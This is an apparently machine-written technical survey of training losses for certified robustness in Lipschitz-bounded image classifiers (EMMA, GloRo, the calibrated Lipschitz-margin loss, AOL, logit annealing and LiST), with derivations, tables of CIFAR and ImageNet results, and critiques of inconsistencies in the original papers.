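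On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their network reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy without generated images. They believed this was the first deterministic certification result on ImageNet. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute, whereas studies of randomized smoothing usually tested about 500 images because the method requires so much computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have since reported higher certified accuracy in *LipNeXt*, using networks with one to two billion parameters.

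The ImageNet result doesn't show how much EMMA contributed, because the paper doesn't compare EMMA with the older loss on that dataset. By the whack-a-mole argument, EMMA should help most on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Even with EMMA, accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. Hu and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet with between 100 and 1,000 classes, using a radius of 1. For an ordinarily trained network, accuracy differed by only 10% between the smallest subset and the full dataset. For the network trained with EMMA, clean and certified accuracy both fell by 30%. One explanation they suggest is that a robust classifier needs a gap of at least 2ε between regions with different labels, so keeping all the boundaries away from the images gets harder with more classes.

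### Whether the next version kept the loss

Later in 2023, four of the five researchers returned to the same architecture in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) and raised certified accuracy at 36/255 to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on ImageNet. They call their training method GloRo regularization and do not mention EMMA by name.

They very probably kept EMMA. They write in an appendix that they followed most of the earlier training settings. They list only two changes, raising the maximum training radius from 72/255 to 108/255 and using new generated images. Lai and colleagues also credit EMMA to both papers.

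The later gains came from other changes, which Hu, Leino and colleagues added one after another.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier LiResNet with generated images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight dense (fully connected) layers added near the output | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal weights in the dense layers already there | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal residual layers in place of the eight new ones | 75.6% | 46.5% |
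| Better generated images, and more of them in each batch | 78.1% | 50.1% |

An orthogonal layer has a norm of exactly 1, so the loss can't reduce the Lipschitz bound by shrinking that norm. The loss still controlled the convolutions' norms. When Hu and colleagues used it to control the dense layers' norms too, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% with orthogonal dense layers. They attribute the difference partly to power iteration, which needs more steps to give a reliable gradient for large dense layers.

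Generated images again had a large effect. Trained only on real images, the final network certified 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100. The 2023 LiResNet with 512 channels had reached 66.9% and 38.3%, also without generated images. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A network with a tightly limited Lipschitz constant tends to underfit, and without generated images it can use much of its capacity on outliers and images very close to the boundary.

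## The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss: matching the scale of the loss to the margin

LMT, GloRo and EMMA add different margins to the logits, but all three then apply softmax without rescaling them. Losch and colleagues objected in 2023 that softmax assumes a fixed scale. If one logit exceeds another by 1, softmax gives the first class about 2.7 times the probability of the second, even if a gap of 1 is very large for that network. Training with a Lipschitz margin lowers L, which also shrinks the gaps between logits. Losch and colleagues argue that images can then stay inside the required margin, and that the decision function can become too smooth to fit the data.

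Their Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL) divides each gap by its Lipschitz bound before applying softmax, so the loss depends on distances in input space. "Calibrated" here means that the scale of the loss matches the margin, not, as is more common, that a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### The effect of output scale

Rescaling the last layer changes the LMT loss but not the certified radii. The table compares the running example, which misses a target radius of 0.5, with a second image that meets it. The second image has logits of (4.0, 2.0, 0.5) and a certified radius of 0.707, again with L = 2.

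| Logits and L multiplied by | Loss, radius 0.354 | Loss, radius 0.707 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 0.003 |

An image that meets the target and one that misses it have almost equal losses at the smallest scale, but at the largest scale nearly all the loss comes from the image that misses.

With two classes, the effect reduces to one formula. Let K be the class-pair bound, and let r be the gap between the true and wrong logits divided by K. For a correct prediction r is the certified radius, and for a wrong one it is negative. The LMT++ loss, which adds ε·K to the wrong logit, is then

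ℓ = log(1 + e^(−K·(r − ε)))

K sets how sharply the loss falls as r passes the target. Suppose K = 2 and the target is ε = 0.15. The derivative of the loss with respect to r measures how strongly each image pulls on the decision boundary. An image exactly on the boundary pulls only 1.7 times as hard as one already certified at 0.5, more than three times the target. Two images certified at 0.5 therefore outweigh one with no certificate, and training may leave the uncertified image inside the margin to widen the margins of the other two.

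*Pay attention to your loss* analyzes the extreme case, in which the logits shrink towards zero. Binary cross-entropy then approaches a straight line, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing the average of r over the training set. The paper proves that, for any error rate below one half, there are two non-overlapping classes on which every classifier that maximizes this average has a higher error rate.

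### Deriving the two-class loss

CLL replaces the accidental factor K in the exponent with a number the user chooses. In its binary form, the network has a single output f(x), the label y is +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of f(x). If K bounds the Lipschitz constant of f, an input must move by at least |f(x)|/K before the output can reach zero. The signed certified radius is therefore r = y·f(x)/K. There is no factor of √2 because only one output changes.

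The next step is to turn r into a probability with the logistic function, h(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), after dividing it by a scale σ. Losch and colleagues fix σ by choosing the probabilities at the two edges of the margin:

h(−ε/σ) = p and h(ε/σ) = 1 − p

The inverse of the logistic function is h⁻¹(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Applying it to both equations and subtracting the first from the second gives 2ε/σ = h⁻¹(1 − p) − h⁻¹(p), so

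σ = 2ε / (h⁻¹(1 − p) − h⁻¹(p))

The two terms in the denominator differ only in sign, so this simplifies to σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p). For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.9 and σ is about 0.022.

Finally, the loss subtracts the target radius from r, as the other margin losses do in their own units:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−(r − ε)/σ))

This is the two-class formula above with 1/σ in place of K. As with LMT, the average loss divided by log 2 is at least the share of uncertified training images, provided K is a valid bound. At test time, the certifier uses neither the subtraction nor σ.

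With σ = 0.022, an image on the decision boundary has about ten million times as much influence on the boundary as one certified at 0.5, so images with large margins no longer have any practical effect on where the boundary goes.

### Slack

The probability p controls how heavily the loss penalizes images that fall short, which Losch and colleagues call slack. After the subtraction, p is also the probability the loss assigns to the true class for an image on the decision boundary, so the loss there is −log p. The table gives the loss at four signed radii, with ε = 0.15.

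| Signed radius r | p = 0.001 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 (misclassified) | 13.81 | 3.50 | 1.18 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 6.91 | 1.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 (at the target) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 (twice the target) | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

With a small p, the loss resembles a steep hinge, almost zero for images that clear the target comfortably and rising quickly for the rest. With a large p, a few failures add little to the loss, and the loss keeps falling as margins widen beyond the target. A small p suits data that a classifier can separate cleanly, while a larger p lets it fail on outliers.

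The printed formula only works for p below 0.5, because the denominator is zero at 0.5 and σ is negative above it. But Losch and colleagues report experiments with p as high as 0.8. Most of the constants in their tables match the formula if p/2 replaces p, so their software very probably used that convention. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check which convention a given value of p follows.

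### What happens to the Lipschitz bound

Rescaling f changes neither r nor the CLL loss. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy and the LMT loss, CLL therefore can't be reduced by enlarging or shrinking the network's last layer.

The direct gradient through K also changes. If q is the probability of the true class in the loss, then with f(x) held fixed

∂ℓ/∂K = (1 − q)·r / (σ·K)

For a correct prediction, this is positive, so training pushes K down. For a wrong prediction, r is negative and training pushes K up, because a larger K shrinks the distance by which the image is wrong. Under LMT with the full addition, every image pushes the bound down.

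Since the data leave the overall scale of f undetermined, K can drift. Losch and colleagues found that widening the output differences also tends to enlarge K, and they add a small penalty, λK², to hold it in check. When they varied λ on CIFAR-10, K grew exponentially as λ fell. Certified accuracy hardly changed for λ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴ and dropped substantially outside that range. (Their main text puts the upper end at 10⁻³, where the supplement already reports a drop.)

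Losch and colleagues attribute the drop at high λ to a loss of complexity in f. The scale invariance makes this doubtful, because shrinking a network's last layer can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without changing the network's predictions, its certificates or the rest of the loss. The penalty therefore excludes no classifier, so any harm must come from its effect on the course of training. Losch and colleagues do not explain the drop at very low λ.

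### The form for several classes

For more than two classes, the supplement applies the same idea to each pair of logits. As in EMMA, κ_i is the certified radius against class i. The loss subtracts ε/σ from the true class's entry and adds ε/σ to each wrong one, which gives

ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^((2ε − κ_i)/σ))

The two shifts add up, so an image meets the loss's target only when κ_i exceeds 2ε for every wrong class. In the binary form, the threshold is ε. Under the multiclass formula as printed, training with ε = 0.15 targets a certified radius of 0.30.

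To compare this with LMT at a target of 0.5, we can set ε = 0.25 and p = 0.05, which makes σ about 0.085. The running example then has κ values of 0.354 and 0.884 and a CLL loss of 1.89, while the image with logits (4.0, 2.0, 0.5) has a CLL loss of 0.08. LMT gave 1.05 and 0.52 for the same two examples. Because all the class-pair bounds are equal here, LMT would give the same losses as CLL if the last layer were 4.2 times as large. CLL fixes that scale in advance, so it doesn't change with the weights.

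Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not have this effect when the network can choose its own scale. Losch and colleagues tried several fixed temperatures with the GloRo loss. Training compensated by resizing the logits, so the temperature did not change the combined Lipschitz constant of the network and loss, and it had little or no effect on accuracy.

### The two-moons experiment

The clearest demonstration uses the two-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking half-circles. Losch and colleagues drew 2,000 training points with noise of at most 0.1 around each, which left a gap of exactly 0.3 between the classes. A perfect classifier can therefore certify every point at a radius of 0.15. They trained seven-layer networks with margin widths (2ε) from 0.2 to 0.5.

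GloRo misclassified or failed to certify some points even at the true width of 0.3, and its boundary straightened as the target width grew. CLL, with p lowered to 10⁻¹² during training, correctly classified and certified every point at the true width. At larger widths, which no classifier could satisfy for all points, its certified accuracy fell slowly.

Varying p at the true width reproduced the whole range of behaviour with one loss. At p = 0.0001, certified accuracy was nearly perfect. At p = 0.25, the result looked much like GloRo's, with points left inside the margin. At p = 0.75, the boundary was close to piecewise linear and no longer followed the half-circles.

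Losch and colleagues also used a method named SOC to train networks whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They tried 3, 7 and 25 layers with three strengths of SOC's margin term, and no combination exceeded 90% certified accuracy. They took this as support for a link between a low Lipschitz constant and an overly smooth classifier.

But a Lipschitz constant of 1 is enough for this dataset. The signed distance to a boundary midway between the classes changes by at most 1 per unit of input distance, and it certifies every point at radius 0.15. *Pay attention to your loss* proves more generally that a 1-Lipschitz network can separate any two classes with a gap between them. The SOC networks had a combined constant of 2 for network and loss, so the loss changed appreciably only over a distance of about 0.5, more than three times the 0.15 radius. The scale of the loss explains their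 failure better than any limit on what the networks could represent.

### The image results

In 2023, Losch and colleagues tested CLL on images by substituting it for the original loss in existing networks and training code. Of the two small networks, 4C3F has four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and 8C2F has eight followed by two. Both originally used the GloRo loss. LipConv-20 has 20 layers and uses SOC. CPL-XL and SLL-XL have 85 layers each and are built from two other kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer. Each cell gives the result with the original loss, then with CLL.

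| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | 77.4% → 77.3% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LipConv-20 | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CPL-XL | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL-XL | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CPL-XL | 47.8% → 47.9% | 33.4% → 36.3% | 12.6% → 21.5% |
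| CIFAR-100, SLL-XL | 46.5% → 46.9% | 36.5% → 36.6% | 23.3% → 23.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | 39.5% → 39.8% | 23.9% → 25.9% | 9.0% → 10.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipConv-20 | 31.7% → 32.6% | 21.0% → 26.0% | 7.5% → 15.5% |

The CLL figures are averages over nine runs. For 4C3F, clean accuracy is 77.6% in the main results, but the nine runs in the supplement average 77.3%. Some of the reported gains also don't match the figures beside them. For LipConv-20 on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, the paper reports a gain of 3.5 points at 36/255, but the two figures differ by 5.0.

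The gains are usually larger at 108/255 than at 36/255. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, Losch and colleagues trained 4C3F for six radii from 0.15 to 1.25 and tested each network at its training radius. CLL certified more images than GloRo at every radius, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

Not all of this is due to the loss. Losch and colleagues adjusted ε and p for each network until its clean accuracy matched or beat the baseline's. In the networks with 1-Lipschitz layers, they also left the last layer unconstrained, which they say gave a slight edge. For 4C3F, the Lipschitz bound also became tighter, and a tighter bound gives larger certificates for the same classifier. An estimated lower limit on the true constant rose from 71% to 80% of the computed bound.

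Replacing SLL-XL's original loss, the AOL loss, with CLL did not improve its results on CIFAR-10. Losch and colleagues explain that the AOL loss already subtracts an offset and divides by a fixed temperature. In a network whose Lipschitz constant is held at 1, this has nearly the same effect as CLL. The result fits the scale argument, because fixing the constant and the temperature also fixes the scale.

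The certified accuracy of the SLL baseline is uncertain. In their 2026 comparison, Hu and colleagues list an extra-large SLL network with the same clean accuracy of 73.3% but lower certified accuracies of 64.8% at 36/255 and 47.1% at 108/255. If the older SLL figures were too high, the CLL figures for that network may be as well, since Losch and colleagues reused published code where they could. LipNeXt has the best results on almost every measure in the same comparison, so the 2023 figures are no longer competitive.

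Raising the slack p from 0.01 to 0.8 with ε fixed lowered 4C3F's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy at 36/255 rose to a peak of 61.9% at p = 0.4. Raising the subtracted offset from 0.15 to 0.2 without changing σ had a similar effect, increasing certified accuracy to 62.0% and reducing clean accuracy to 76.2%.

### Whether large Lipschitz constants help

Losch and colleagues present their results as evidence that certified networks benefit from larger Lipschitz constants. Two different constants are involved, and how well the claim holds depends on which one is meant.

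The constant of the network alone is K. In their tables, it is far larger with CLL than with GloRo.

| CIFAR-10 network | K, network alone | K, network and loss | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4C3F, GloRo | 7.4 | 7.4 | 59.6% |
| 4C3F, CLL | 72.1 | 11.6 | 61.4% |
| 6C2F, CLL | 709.3 | 11.6 | 61.3% |

The 6C2F network, which has six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, has a Lipschitz constant K almost ten times that of 4C3F but practically the same certified accuracy. This is expected, because when the loss does not depend on the scale of the output, training does not control the size of K.

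The network and loss together have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which limits how fast the input to the final softmax can change as the image changes. The user sets this constant through ε and p, so the network doesn't learn it, and rescaling the network does not affect it. Losch and colleagues test the effect of increasing it in a sweep on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures are for the 8C2F network with ε = 0.5, from one run per setting.

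| p | K, network and loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 37.1% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 10.6 | 39.7% | 25.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.001 | 15.2 | 40.7% | 24.8% | 9.4% |

Doubling the constant raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius by 2.6 points. At the smaller radius, the middle setting was best, but its lead was within the variation between runs. Brau and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of temperature, with a higher temperature improving certified accuracy at large radii and lowering clean accuracy.

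Losch and colleagues did find one pair of settings in which a larger constant came with better results overall. Raising ε to 0.75 and lowering p to 0.005 gave a constant of 8.0, with 37.5% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 26.0% and 12.0%. The gains over the first row of the table are 0.4, 0.3 and 0 points. These gains are too small to establish a benefit with one run each, and the target radius changed along with the constant.

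A narrower claim still holds, that the scale of the loss can be too small. Experiments on 1-Lipschitz networks with no large constant in the network support this. In *Pay attention to your loss*, one such network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so it could fit an extremely irregular boundary despite the constraint. A small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 once the scale in the loss suited the task. The paper attributes much of the poor accuracy reported for such networks to leaving that scale at its default.

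The scale has to be right during training, because changing it afterwards has no effect on predictions or certificates. Chiron and colleagues compared setting the scale during training with setting it afterwards, each time looking for the scale at which a network's confidence best matched its accuracy. When they trained a separate network for each Lipschitz constant, the best constant was about 32. When they trained a 1-Lipschitz network and then rescaled its logits, the best factor was only about 1.85. They attribute most of the difference to the 1-Lipschitz network being much less accurate than the one trained at 32.

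## Fixed offsets in networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

The calibrated loss handles a network's changing scale by dividing each gap by the Lipschitz bound. An alternative is to keep the scale from changing by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design choice in the literature.

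With L fixed at 1, the certified radius is M/√2, so a target radius ε requires a margin of √2·ε, which the user can calculate before training. Kesidis and colleagues found that a fixed margin gave little protection in a network with unlimited L, but here the layers limit L to 1.

Halving the last layer of the running example gives logits of (1.5, 1.0, 0.25) and L = 1, and leaves the certified radius at 0.354. Under Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), this image could reach a target of 0.5 through a wider margin or a smaller L. With L fixed at 1, only the margin can change, and it has to grow from 0.5 to 0.707. The loss can still reshape the function, for example by making it rise more steeply between two classes, but the certificate assumes a slope of up to 1 everywhere, so a flatter slope does not increase the certified radius.

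### Moving the margin to the true logit

Most losses for 1-Lipschitz networks subtract an offset u from the true logit instead of adding it to every wrong one. To see that the two are equivalent, start with the probability of the true class after the subtraction and multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by e^u:

e^(F_y − u) / (e^(F_y − u) + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i)) = e^(F_y) / (e^(F_y) + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i + u))

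The right side is the probability after adding u to every wrong logit. The same step works for each wrong class, so the two methods give the same probabilities, loss and gradients. An offset of √2·ε therefore gives exactly the LMT loss for L = 1.

The equivalence requires the same addition for every wrong class. A single offset can't reproduce EMMA, which adds a different amount to each.

### The AOL loss

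In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) combined this loss with a layer they call AOL. The layer starts with an unrestricted weight matrix P and divides each column i by the square root of Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij, the sum of absolute values in row i of PᵀP. They prove that the rescaled matrix has spectral norm at most 1.

For the matrix P with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), PᵀP has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Both rows sum to 45, so the layer divides both columns of P by √45, or 6.71. The singular values fall from 6.71 and 2.24 to 1 and 0.33. If the columns of P were at right angles, both singular values would become 1. Matrices whose columns are not at right angles produce smaller outputs, which makes a wide margin harder to reach. Training therefore tends towards nearly orthogonal weights, even without the penalty that Parseval networks use.

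The AOL loss for an image is

ℓ = t · cross-entropy(softmax((F − u·y) / t))

where F is the list of logits, y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and t is the temperature. Prach and Lampert set u = √2, which corresponds to a target radius of 1. They chose t = 1/4 to keep the gradient's magnitude close to 1 as long as an image's margin is below 1/2.

In the two-class case, the factor t in front of the loss cancels the division by t inside it, so the derivative with respect to the true logit has size 1 − p_y, where p_y is the true class's probability after the subtraction and division.

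| Margin | Certified radius | Gradient size, t = 1/4 | Gradient size, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

At the lower temperature, images far below the target have almost full influence on the weights, while images well above it have little.

### What temperature does to the target

Dividing all the logits by t doesn't change their order, so the shifted true logit is still the highest exactly when M > u, and the target radius is u/√2 at every temperature. The temperature only changes how sharply the loss separates images above that radius from those below it. The AOL loss is at least the shortfall max(0, u − M) and exceeds it by at most t·log N for N classes. With ten classes, this excess is at most 0.58 at t = 1/4 and 2.30 at t = 1. The running example's margin falls short of u = √2 by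 0.91, and its AOL loss is 0.93.

If the software divided by t before subtracting u, the target radius would be t·u/√2, which is 0.25 instead of 1 for the AOL settings.

Prach and Lampert tested five offsets on CIFAR-10 with their smallest network, changing t in proportion to u. All values except the target radius are percentages, and the last four columns give certified accuracy.

| Target radius | t | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
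|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The best target was always roughly two to four times the test radius. The targets are widely spaced, and the 0.4-point lead at 36/255 is not reliable, since the same network with the same settings has certified accuracies 0.4 to 0.8 points lower in the paper's main results. Because u and t changed together, the sweep can't separate their effects.

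A target of 16 did not make the network constant. In LMT, a very large target favours a constant function because its L = 0 removes the added margin. A fixed offset still applies in full to a constant function, so flattening the network doesn't reduce it. When u is far above any margin the network can reach, the two-class loss is close to u − M. Training then approximately maximizes the average margin, which can raise the error rate. This is consistent with the fall in clean accuracy to 48.2%.

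### Why every margin cannot keep growing

Two images of different classes limit each other's certified radii. Suppose x belongs to class y, x′ belongs to class i, and the images are a distance d apart. The difference F_y − F_i is at least M(x) at the first image and at most −M(x′) at the second. In a 1-Lipschitz network it can change by at most √2·d between them, so

M(x) + M(x′) ≤ √2·d

Dividing by √2 shows that the two certified radii add up to at most d. If the images are 1.0 apart and one has a radius of 0.8, the other's radius is at most 0.2.

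Lai and colleagues give a statistical argument for a similar limit. They use the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image, falls in a straight line as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

average ramp loss ≥ P_e − 2ℜ − 3·√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

P_e is the network's error rate on new images. ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions of the given kind can fit random labels. A network that can't memorize its training images must make errors on them at nearly the same rate as on new ones, and each error adds 1 to the total ramp loss. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.016. If ℜ were 0.02 and P_e were 20%, the average ramp loss would be at least 0.14.

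To connect this to the Lipschitz constant, Lai and colleagues bound ℜ by L/τ times the average length of the image vectors. This bound is far too loose to give a useful number. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR image has length 27.7 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with L = τ = 1 the bound on ℜ for such images is 27.7. The theorem then gives a lower bound of about −55 on a loss that is never negative. It supports the idea that limited capacity limits margins, but it does not establish a limit for any of their networks.

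In their more direct measurements of training margins for three losses, no image had a margin above 2.0, and strengthening a term that rewards wide margins did not change this.

### Logit annealing

That term, certificate regularization, subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues object that its gradient jumps when an image becomes correctly classified and that already confidently classified images dominate training. They plot the gradient against the probability of the true class, where it grows without limit. The gradient with respect to the margin is a constant γ, but the objection still holds, because with γ = 0.5 and a true-class probability of 0.99, the term pushes up the true logit 50 times as hard as cross-entropy does.

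Their logit annealing loss instead reduces the influence of images with ample margins:

ℓ = −T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y, with p = softmax((F − ξ·y) / T)

The offset ξ and temperature T have the same roles as in the AOL loss, and setting β to zero gives the AOL loss. The new factor, which comes from the focal loss, is close to 1 while p_y is small and shrinks quickly as p_y approaches 1. The standard settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

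The table shows the size of the loss's derivative with respect to M for a two-class image under these settings, which measures how strongly the loss on that image drives training toward a wider margin.

| Margin | Certified radius | Push without annealing, β = 0 | Push with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

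Annealing concentrates training on images near the decision boundary. It also makes the offset a poor guide to the effective target radius. An offset of 2 nominally requires a radius of 1.41, but at that radius the push toward a larger margin has nearly vanished. It falls to half its maximum at a margin of about 1.1, or a radius of 0.78.

A low average loss also guarantees much less about the share of certified images with β = 5 than with β = 0. An image that misses the target has a loss of at least T·log 2, or 0.52, when β = 0, but this minimum falls to 0.016 when β = 5.

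For the small LipConvNet networks, Lai and colleagues used ξ = 2√2, which raises the nominal target radius to 2. They describe this as an oversight in the implementation.

### How much logit annealing helped

Lai and colleagues tested the loss on LipConvNets and on BRONet, their larger architecture, whose orthogonal layers use the block reflector construction. In the table, M and L are the medium and large versions of BRONet. Each cell gives the percentage without and then with logit annealing. The baseline for LipConvNet is plain cross-entropy.

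| Network and dataset | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 77.5 → 76.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 29.2 → 32.6 |
| LipConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 48.5 → 48.6 | 34.1 → 35.4 | 14.4 → 16.1 |
| LipConvNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 38.0 → 39.4 | 26.3 → 28.1 | 10.3 → 11.6 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | 80.5 → 81.2 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 42.7 → 40.7 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
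| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | 40.5 → 41.2 | 26.9 → 29.0 | 10.1 → 12.1 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 17.5 → 19.6 |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose or stayed level in every row, but at 108/255 it fell for both BRONets on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues say the loss is more effective on larger datasets. The BRONet results are consistent with this, but for LipConvNet the largest gain at 108/255 was on CIFAR-10.

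These comparisons don't isolate the annealing factor, because replacing plain cross-entropy with the new loss also introduces an offset and a temperature. Lai and colleagues did vary β alone, using a LipConvNet on CIFAR-100.

| Accuracy | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.63% | 48.57% | 49.09% | 49.02% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 35.48% | 35.68% | 35.58% | 35.72% |
| Certified at 72/255 | 24.36% | 24.78% | 24.46% | 24.34% |
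| Certified at 108/255 | 17.19% | 16.66% | 16.38% | 16.05% |

As β rose, certified accuracy hardly changed at the smallest radius and fell steadily at the largest. The fall would make sense if stronger annealing makes training stop widening margins sooner. The sweep did not include β = 0, so the offset and temperature may account for much of the gain over cross-entropy.

The distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 supports the claim that the logit annealing loss spreads margins more evenly than certificate regularization. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization added, and 0.284 with logit annealing. The variance was 0.100 with certificate regularization and 0.080 with logit annealing.

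On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to an existing LiResNet one at a time. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 35.3% to 36.6% with the loss, to 37.1% with a new pooling layer, and to 37.6% with the block reflector layers. The loss contributed 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained.

BRONet's first layer is an ordinary convolution without a fixed norm, and the ImageNet version has six more, so the network is not entirely 1-Lipschitz by construction. For these layers, Lai and colleagues combined logit annealing with EMMA, using a target radius of 108/255 on the smaller datasets and 72/255 on ImageNet. The loss can still lower L through these layers, so the fixed offset corresponds to a fixed radius only once L stops changing.

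### LiST: setting the Lipschitz constant by calibration

Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's logits by a temperature τ gives a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1/τ. The AOL temperature of 1/4 is thus equivalent to L = 4, with the offset also multiplied by 4. Chiron and colleagues therefore drop the temperature from the loss and choose L instead. Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), sets L so that the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

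A standard repair for a badly calibrated network is temperature scaling. It uses held-out images to find the number T\* by which the finished network's logits should be divided to minimize cross-entropy. An overconfident network has T\* above 1. The division leaves the certified radii unchanged. LiST repeats this measurement during training and lets the network adapt to each new scale:

1. Set aside 10% of the training images and start with L = 1.
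2. Train for one epoch on the rest.
3. Compute T\* on the images set aside.
4. Replace L with L/T\* and return to step 2.
5. Stop when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs.
6. Fix L, return the held-out images to the training set, and train for 100 more epochs.

For example, if L is 40 and T\* is 1.1, the next epoch uses L = 36.4. Early in training the network is underconfident, so L rises quickly. It falls once the network becomes overconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another, near 34.7.

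Chiron and colleagues compared LiST with ResNet-18 networks trained at a fixed L on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, used here with perturbations of length up to 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Calibration error | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified at 36/255 |
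|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset ξ = 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

Calibration alone selected a network with high clean accuracy but rather low certified accuracy. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated constant doesn't necessarily maximize certified robustness, and they use the offset to increase it. With ξ = 3, certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher than at L = 4 with no offset, and clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Calibration error differed most clearly, at 1.2% with the offset and 13.5% without it.

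The offset also affects the choice of L. Training with an offset widens the gaps between logits, which makes the network more confident when it predicts without the offset. This raises T\*, so LiST lowers L. If the software subtracts the offset from the logits at their current scale, the target radius is ξ/(√2·L), so an offset of 3 corresponds to a radius of 0.06 at L = 34.7 but 0.53 at L = 4. With LiST, the user therefore tunes only the offset, but can no longer use it to specify the radius directly.

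The certified accuracy without an offset is uncertain. The main comparison gives 34.5%, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but a second table lists 25.8% for CIFAR-10 with the full training set, at nearly the same L and clean accuracy. The paper does not explain the difference.

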